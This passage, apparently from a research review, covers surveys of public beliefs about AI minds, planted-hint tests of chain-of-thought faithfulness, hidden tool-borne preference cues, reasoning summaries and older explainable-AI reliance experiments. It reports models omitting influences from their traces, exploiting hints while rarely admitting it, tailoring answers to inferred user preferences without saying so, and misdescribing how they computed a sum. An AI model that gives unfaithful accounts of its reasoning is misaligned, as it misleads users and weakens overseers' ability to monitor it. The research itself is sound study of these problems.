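In the interviews, blaming a chatbot was a poor sign of believing that it has intentions, and the survey's statement about responsibility is relevant to that problem. In the survey, 65% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for their decisions, but only 20% thought the systems could tell right from wrong. Many respondents may have been thinking of the companies. Others perhaps wanted somebody to answer for the damage, without considering whether a program can.

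In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults an open-ended question about which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, and sorted the replies into categories (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or LLMs (6%). Only 3% named search engines.

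That 3% does not contradict Searchlight's 45%, because Pew asked what people associate with AI, not how they think it works. Someone can think of ChatGPT first and still believe that it works like a search engine. Pew's results do suggest that films such as *The Terminator*, which some respondents mentioned, are not the first thing most Americans connect with AI, though they may still shape what people imagine a chatbot could become.

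### Whether it has a mind

The longest series of figures on beliefs about AI minds comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run since 2021. One question is whether any robots or AIs that currently exist are sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the newest published results. Of 1,099 US adults surveyed in November and December 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% said they weren't sure. In the 2021 and 2023 rounds, between 18% and 20% said yes.

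The share of people who believed in sentient AI hardly changed between the first two rounds, even though ChatGPT came out between them, in November 2022. When the researchers asked about ChatGPT by name in 2023, only 10% called it sentient. However, *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that broader measures of perceived mind in AI and moral concern for it rose significantly from 2021 to 2023. These results are compatible, because people can credit a machine with more thinking without calling it sentient. The institute ran another round in 2025, but the summary gives no results from it.

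Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), and two thirds of them attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. Participants rated it from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). The two thirds are everyone who chose a number above 1, so a person who chose 3 because she didn't want to rule anything out counts the same as a person who chose 95. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, uses the same scale.

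Colombatto and Fleming wrote that most participants attributed "some possibility" of consciousness to ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Is AI conscious?* (2024), changed this to "some degree of consciousness" and added "Most people say yes" to its headline. Live Science then published *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Thinking that something might be conscious is very different from thinking that it is slightly conscious, and both differ from thinking that it is conscious. The ratings still have some meaning, since people who gave ChatGPT higher ratings also tended to credit it with more of the mental states that go with conscious experience.

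*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides a better estimate because its respondents gave probabilities. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers, telling them that subjective experience meant the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. Some respondents in each group estimated the chance that AI systems already had it. The median estimate was 5% among the public and 1% among the AI researchers. The means were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large numbers.

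Someone who puts the chance at 5% would probably not choose the lowest rating on Colombatto and Fleming's scale. So both studies may describe a public in which most people doubt that chatbots are conscious but few rule it out.

These doubts may not last. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, a majority of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. As AI systems do more of this work, people who hold that belief will have to give it up or conclude that the systems have experiences. Among the AI researchers surveyed, no majority thought that any of the listed tasks required subjective experience.

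Fear that an AI is scheming depends more on believing it has intentions than on believing it is conscious, but pollsters have asked about intentions less often. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that in September 2025, 37% of respondents said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it probably or definitely does not, and 16% weren't sure. Verasight presents these as the views of "Americans" and cites a survey of 1,519 adults, but only 353 people answered the question. Its *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* covers another question from the same survey, also answered by 353 people, and describes those respondents as people who have used AI for mental-health or emotional support.

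If the 353 are the same people, as seems likely, the 37% comes from a group unusually open to treating a chatbot as a person. The margin of error is also large, at 6.8 points. The pollsters did not define "intention", so respondents could say yes if they thought the assistant intended to help them, if they thought it intended to keep them talking, or if they meant the company's intentions.

### Why heavy users see more mind

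Colombatto and Fleming also found that more frequent users of tools like ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to them. Each participant answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether the use or the belief came first. Long exposure to a fluent character that writes "I" may persuade people that it has a mind, but people who already sense a mind in the chatbot may also enjoy its company more and return to it. Loneliness or enthusiasm for technology could increase both use and belief. Some people also choose high numbers on every scale, which could make the two answers correlate.

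The pattern is unstable in the 2024 AIMS data. Besides the national sample, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. The Prolific group knew AI much better, and 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. Yet only 11% thought sentient AI already exists, compared with 17% nationally, and they scored about five points lower on the survey's index of mind perception.

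This does not show that experience makes people sceptical. The Prolific group was also more liberal, more educated and less religious, and the differences that Pauketat and colleagues measured did not explain the gap. Their analysis links exposure to AI with higher mind perception, so that alone should have put the Prolific group above the national sample. The survey measured exposure by how often people read or watch anything about AI, including films and news. Differences in this exposure mattered more than differences in direct experience with AI. If that result holds up, part of the supposed effect of using chatbots could come from stories about them.

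Even estimates of how many people use AI vary widely between surveys. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots. Three months later, Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Growth in use is unlikely to explain such a large difference in three months. People may disagree about whether reading an AI summary above their search results counts as use, which would also make comparisons between "users" and "non-users" less reliable.

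Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether changes in use come before changes in belief. The IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, has designed such a study, with six rounds of questions about AI perceptions and a separate set for people who still don't use AI. But people who start using a chatbot more will also see more of everything the product displays, and probably more news about it, so repeated surveys could not show whether the character, the reasoning panel or the streaming text changed their beliefs.

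## Technical tests of whether written reasoning reports what the model did

Users may read a chatbot's reasoning panel as a record of why it answered as it did. Surveys of users cannot show whether that reading is correct, so researchers have to experiment on the model. They usually change something that affects the answer and then check whether the reasoning trace mentions it.

### The planted-hint test

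Suppose the user who asked about ibuprofen and her blood-pressure tablets adds, "My sister's a nurse and she thinks it's fine." The chatbot's answer changes from no to yes, but its trace discusses only dosage and kidneys. The trace has left out the sister's opinion, which affected the answer.

The planted-hint test repeats this on a large scale, usually with multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

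1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Faithfulness rate = (answers that moved to the hinted option and whose traces acknowledge the hint) ÷ (all answers that moved to the hinted option)

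Cases where the model ignored the hint drop out, because the trace had no influence to report.

Some answers would have changed to the hinted option even without the hint, because models usually sample their answers and can choose B once and C the next time. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher can ask the question again without the hint and count changes to the same option. Suppose a model first gives some other answer to 1,000 questions, then changes to the hinted option on 200 of them when the hint is added, and 90 of those 200 traces mention the hint. The raw share of traces that mention the hint is 90/200, or 45%. If 40 of the 1,000 answers change to that option when the questions are repeated without the hint, the hint probably explains only 160 of the 200 changes. If none of the traces for the other 40 mention the hint, the corrected rate is 90/160, or 56%. If they mention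 it as often as the rest, the rate stays at 45%. An uncorrected rate can therefore make traces look less faithful than they are.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this baseline much more thoroughly. They asked three small open models 800 questions each, 200 or 500 times per question, both without a hint and with a hint credited to a professor, a friend or a dog. Unless the model was already nearly certain either way, a given source's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about the same amount on average, whatever that option's starting probability. The log-odds of an option with probability p are log(p/(1−p)), so a fixed increase multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

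An increase of 1, for example, multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so an option the model chose 30% of the time would rise to about 54%. The model would have given about 30 of every 54 hinted answers without the hint, and a single trace doesn't show which ones. The test can estimate a rate across many questions, but it cannot prove that the hint caused any particular answer.

Hints also influenced two of the models when the prompt said the source was never right, so a trace that dismisses a hint as unreliable would not prove the hint had no effect. Some traces more openly showed reliance on the hint, including one from Qwen 3.5 2B that contained the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

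Researchers can also design tests so that the results need less correction for chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and counts only changes from a correct answer to the hinted wrong one. Young used multiple-choice questions and reported uncorrected rates, but set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness.

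### What the tests have found

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, which tested six kinds of hint on two models. According to Young, traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and traces from DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space does not explain the omission. When further training led models to exploit hints more, under 2% of traces acknowledged this.

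Young's own study tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with more explicit versions of the same six hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate.

Young scored every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a keyword search passed any trace that used the hint's distinctive words, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

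| What the hint said about the suggested answer | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
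| All of these | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The keyword method counted nearly all of those traces as acknowledgments, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the professor and then argue from chemistry to the professor's answer, and whether that trace is faithful depends partly on how faithfulness is defined.

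DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so quoting "25%" as the share of honest reasoning in chatbots reads too much into it.

A low rate of acknowledging hints does not show that a model is concealing them on purpose. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model trying to hide bad influences would presumably do the reverse.

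### Influences the user can't see

A hint in the user's message is an easy case because she knows she typed it. Chatbots also use stored notes, retrieved pages and other text that the product adds. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested the influence of such text on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

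Gema and colleagues planted cues about what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue suggested that the user was liberal or conservative. It appeared with identical wording in either the user's message or a tool result. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers then counted how many of the answers that matched the preference had a trace in which the model stated a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

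All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a user message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

Some of these matches may be luck. Each question had two sides, so a model that ignored the cue could still pick the side the cue favored. As a control, the researchers excluded a case if the same model took a firm position without any cue. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model with no firm position may still pick a side at random when given a cue. If models ignored cues from tools more often, more of the matches with those cues would be accidental, and there would have been no decision to follow the cue for the trace to include.

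Even so, the result is a problem for users who rely on a panel to find out what information the product has about them, because the influences they had no other way of noticing were the least likely to appear in the traces.

Outsiders cannot run these tests properly on the leading closed models, because they don't get the raw traces. Anthropic's 2025 test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still returned them. For newer models, the companies' own statements are mostly general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". The hint test measures a different property, since a trace can predict well what a model will do next and still omit one of the reasons.

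### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

While planted hints reveal omissions, another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a model describing its own method incorrectly. The researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

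The explanation describes a correct way to add but misreports how the model did it. Such a misreport also doesn't require a motive. The model learned from human writing how people explain addition, while training separately produced a way of doing addition inside the network, and nothing guaranteed that the two would match.

The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the finding counts most directly against what O'Brien and colleagues call "native explainability", the belief that a model can accurately explain its output when asked. A trace written before the answer has a better chance of being accurate, because the model can use it when answering.

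### When the steps do the work

A model can add two-digit numbers without writing anything down, but many problems are too hard to solve that way. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that a model answering in a single pass has no scratch work and no chance to change its approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, while o1, which reasons in writing first, solved 74% with one attempt at each. The two models also differed in training, so the written steps may not explain the whole difference. But o1's accuracy rose as it spent longer reasoning, which is harder to explain if the text has no effect.

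When an answer depends on intermediate results, the model has to keep them somewhere, and the obvious place is its written reasoning. Anthropic's guide uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The displayed reasoning shows repeated division with remainders of 147, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. On a much longer calculation of the same kind, a model that lost its remainders would probably fail.

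The main reason not to generalise from the hint tests to all traces is that a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, whether or not the trace mentions the professor. If following the hint required a page of calculation, we would expect the calculation to appear in the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites and agrees with the evaluation group METR, which argues that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful.

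That paper also shows how much more a raw trace reveals than an answer does. Young searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained such words, and none of the 819 answers did. The trace figures are probably somewhat too high, because the search terms included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a long trace may contain by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the influences that the traces disclose.

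A more direct way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If a mistake inserted in the third step changes the answer, the model was using that step. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran this test on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a great deal by task, as Young reports.

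The second of Young's papers cites contrary evidence from Boppana and colleagues, who read models' internal activity and found that the models often settle on an answer early but keep writing as if undecided. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments in which reasoning traces led to correct answers even though the text meant nothing to a human reader. So the text may help a model reach its answer even if the words don't mean what they appear to mean.

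The argument also depends on a model being able to do only limited computation without writing. This may be less true of newer designs. The trade outlet Forkast reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that makes its traces less legible than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a network can do more of its computation internally, fewer problems will require it to write out the steps.

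### What a summary leaves out

Almost all of this evidence concerns raw traces, such as those that DeepSeek-R1 exposes, and not the summaries in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's products.

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning trace as reasons for hiding the raw trace from users. OpenAI wanted to check the trace for signs of manipulation, and reasoned that this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore could not train the trace to follow company policy or please users, and it did not want to show users a trace without that training. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages, and said it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

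Anthropic's guide says that summaries prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one kind of misuse, distillation, which means training another model on an advanced model's outputs. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning to stop rivals from doing this without permission, and argues that a copied model could gain dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards. Several current Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. A user could easily think the model has something to hide, when the company has a commercial and security policy against revealing that reasoning.

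Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. These summaries can be empty, but Google always returns an encrypted representation of the reasoning, even when the model did very little of it.

A summary has to drop most of the text. OpenAI says the reasoning behind one response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, while a panel might show a few paragraphs. The summariser is likely to cut false starts and passing remarks, which could include a sentence like "the user's sister thinks it's fine". If raw traces acknowledged a hint 70% of the time and the summariser kept half of those acknowledgments, the panel would disclose the hint only 35% of the time. When the hint was missing, a reader could not tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out. Anthropic states that summarisation preserves the key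 ideas, but the summariser can fail to identify an idea as key even when it affected the answer.

Summaries may also add things. In a sample OpenAI gives developers, the answer to "What is the capital of France?" is six words long, while the reasoning summary runs to nearly 80. The summary is in the first person and includes a thought about adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. A reader might well picture someone choosing a tone, but without the raw trace she can't tell whether the model wrote anything like this or the summariser added it.

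### Which inferences are sound

What appears in a panel is better evidence than what is missing from it. If a user's kidney trouble appears there and she hasn't mentioned it in this conversation, she can reasonably infer that the product has a note about it and, with less confidence, that the note affected the answer. If her sister's opinion doesn't appear in the panel, it may still have affected the answer.

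She can also treat the steps as an argument and check them. The remainders in the divisor problem are right whether or not the model used them to reach its answer, and anyone can verify them with a calculator. For a medical question, she would need a pharmacist or a reliable reference. A convincing explanation doesn't replace these checks, because people shown a reasoning trace tend to accept more answers, including wrong ones.

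Panels often list actions such as web searches alongside the reasoning. When the product's software records these actions, the list is good evidence that they took place. In 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok learned from such a display that it was searching for Elon Musk's opinions. The surrounding text is less reliable evidence of why the model ran a search.

An empty reasoning panel is poor evidence that the model did no reasoning, since many Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The model may also have skipped reasoning because the question was easy, and the two cases can look the same on screen.

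Statements of intention need the most care. "I want to reassure her" in a summary is weak evidence about what the model was doing and no evidence that it feels anything. But a developer who finds a plan to deceive a customer in a raw trace would be foolish to ignore it just because traces are sometimes unfaithful. The hint tests mostly detect omissions, and a trace that omits one influence may still describe the plan accurately. Dismissing all written reasoning as mere performance is as much a mistake as reading it as a transcript of thought, particularly on problems the model could not have solved without writing.

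## Earlier experiments on explanations of AI decisions

A reasoning panel may change what its readers think and do, whether or not it reports what the model did. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) were studying such effects years before chatbots displayed reasoning. Their systems priced apartments, assessed loans or judged whether a review was positive, and the explanations were mostly charts, formulas or highlighted words.

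The experiments measured three outcomes that people easily confuse: whether someone who reads an explanation feels informed, whether she can predict what the system will do in a new case, and whether she relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. The user who asked about ibuprofen could finish reading the panel feeling well informed about how the chatbot weighed her kidney trouble, be unable to predict its answer about a different painkiller, and take the tablets whether or not the advice was sound.

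### Feeling informed

An explanation with almost no content can make people feel informed. In an older psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, used the same method with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

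| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With groups of ten, these numbers are only suggestive. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and the group without explanations apparently never saw that promise. Some people may have chosen salad because of the promise rather than the word "since".

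Later work makes the effect look less dependable. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw these explanations than when they saw none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Perhaps this is because people have opinions about pop songs that they don't have about calorie calculations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human.

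A real explanation can also leave people with more confidence than understanding. Rozenblit and Keil found this overconfidence in people's understanding of zippers and can openers, and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who played private lenders and saw a model's estimate of each borrower's default risk.

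The explanations used SHAP, a popular method that divides the gap between a model's average prediction and one particular prediction among the inputs. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's prediction by 7 percentage points from a starting figure of 32%. Each explanation covered a single borrower, and participants had to work out the model's general behaviour from a table of these explanations. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online.

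| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output in eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own scores | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People scored poorly, getting on average 2.85 of the 8 predictions right with a moderator and 2.66 without, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. Before seeing any explanations, the online group had rated its understanding above 4, the level at which people think they understand the relative importance of each input.

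The final drop in ratings is weak evidence of an illusion in Rozenblit and Keil's sense, because anyone might lower their rating after a bad score. The drop after writing is better evidence, but it was significant only when a moderator was present. People working alone stayed confident until they saw their scores, and people who read a chatbot's explanation at home don't get scores.

Technical training does not reliably protect people from misreading explanations. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 data scientists used SHAP or a rival tool to examine a model that predicted income. The task contained six common problems. To create one, the researchers changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. Another participant looked at the jump and said, "Not sure why,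 but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Ten of them realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but they could have recognised this without the charts.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave 97 of them scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to what the charts showed. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as other participants found the genuine ones, and were about as ready to deploy the model. Neither study included a group without any tool. Kaur and colleagues can therefore show that people who missed most of the problems still felt confident,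 but not that the charts made anyone worse at finding problems.

### Predicting what the system will do

A stricter test of understanding is to ask people to predict what a system will do. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work out the output of models that researchers regard as easy to interpret. Even with these models, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

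Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured prediction and reliance separately. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model varied. Only some people saw its formula. In most of the experiments, the model used either two features or eight.

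If m is the model's price, g the participant's guess at what the model will predict, and u her own estimate of the real price, the two main measures are:

- Simulation error = |m − g|
- Deviation = |m − u|

Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million, it predicts $1.2 million, and she then estimates the real price at $1 million. Her simulation error is $100,000 and her deviation is $200,000. A small simulation error suggests that she can predict the model. Whether a small deviation is good or bad depends on whether the model's price is right.

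People who saw the formula of the two-feature model had the smallest simulation error. This is unsurprising, because the formula mostly added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

People can also predict more complex systems. In the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people predicted algorithms correctly 85% of the time when the algorithms were "available, compact, and aligned", meaning that each applied one familiar concept much as the person would. They were right 54% of the time for the other algorithms, where guessing would give 50%. One of the predictable algorithms used GPT-4o to rate writing quality.

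This 2026 result is good evidence that ordinary people can form useful expectations about complex AI, but it does not show that they understand the AI. One participant simply put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used a formula that combined likes, retweets and views. The test was also fairly easy, because it paired posts that the algorithm ranked very high with posts it ranked very low.

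The alignment condition limits the result further. If an algorithm is aligned when its judgments match the person's own, people predict best where the system rarely surprises them. Most users can predict that a chatbot will name the right capital of France. To predict when it will get a drug interaction wrong, they would have to know where its answers differ from the truth, and they usually ask because they don't know the truth. Popowski and colleagues accept that spotting errors is a different task from predicting ordinary behaviour, and that it often takes some knowledge of how the system works inside.

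### Relying on it only when it is right

The apartment experiments show that being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily lead people to rely on it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy it. People who saw a simple formula didn't follow the model any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. In the first experiment, those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions, but their own estimates were just as far from those predictions.

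The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added the full $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Although seeing the formula had made the model easier to predict, it also made this mistake harder to correct, and people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

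A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result, but a third, in which people recorded their own estimates before they saw the model, did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. With the warning, there was no significant difference between the formula and the closed box. Transparency therefore doesn't have to keep people from noticing mistakes, but they may need a reason to look at the case as well as the explanation.

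Many earlier XAI studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost all of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such studies, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI more often will probably raise their accuracy.

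Simple arithmetic shows why. In a yes-or-no task, let p be the share of cases that the AI gets right, a the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. Then:

Her accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and an explanation makes a user 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. She is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but her accuracy changes by 10 × (2p − 1) points, where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. She gains 7.4 points if the AI is right 87% of the time and nothing if it is right half the time.

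Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law school admission questions. For the reviews, they paid a bonus that nobody could earn just by copying the AI. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. One of the researchers prepared these arguments, including plausible ones for the wrong answers.

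People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve the results further. On beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy when they saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words that favoured its answer. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

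With book reviews, explanations improved people's performance by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes and learned to discount it. If so, explanations mislead people least on questions they could have answered without the AI's help.

### When the explanation is ordinary prose

SHAP charts describe how a model's inputs affected its output, whereas a chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons to believe that its answer is true. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and noted which features of its answers made people rely on them. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it.

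The researchers then had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of an imaginary LLM called Theta. They had prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to control what people saw. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as Bansal and colleagues had found with simpler systems. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so their confidence didn't show whether the added material had helped. The benefit of sources presumably depends on people opening them, which the chatbot users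 CNTI interviewed seldom did.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This finding is less certain because Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. If contradictions do make people more cautious, a product that removes them from its explanations could also remove a useful warning.

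Palod and colleagues, who later tested reasoning traces, cite other experiments on LLM explanations. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate an LLM's accuracy when they see its default explanations. Bo and colleagues tried several ways to reduce people's reliance on LLM advice. People accepted bad advice less often, but their reliance did not become more appropriate overall, perhaps because they also turned down good advice.

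Sharma and colleagues found that people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw only one kind. Chatbot users are nearly always in that position, since they see a single explanation.

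## Experiments on showing the model's reasoning

More recent experiments apply the same methods to the model's written reasoning. Some researchers show it to one group and hide it from another, while others change its content or how the interface displays it. Most of these experiments measure whether people agree with the AI, trust it or catch its mistakes, and hardly any test whether people believe the text is a record of what the model did.

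### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues tested whether a reasoning trace helps people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

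The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, and the third saw the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. For the fourth group, another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument for the answer, and for the fifth, it wrote arguments on both sides. The last column of the table shows false trust, the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

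| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
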